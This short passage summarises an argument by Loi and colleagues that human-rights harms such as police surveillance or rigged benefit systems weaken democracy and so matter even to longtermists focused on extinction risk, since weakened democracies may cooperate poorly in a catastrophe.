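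Loi and colleagues' most useful argument for cooperation is one that a longtermist could accept. They point out that human-rights violations can weaken democracy, and that a weakened democracy may be unable to cooperate with other countries when a catastrophe threatens. On this view, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to oppose police surveillance or rigged benefit systems. The researchers suspect that longtermists neglect such risks because long chains of causes are hard to model, but they acknowledge that this needs empirical research.
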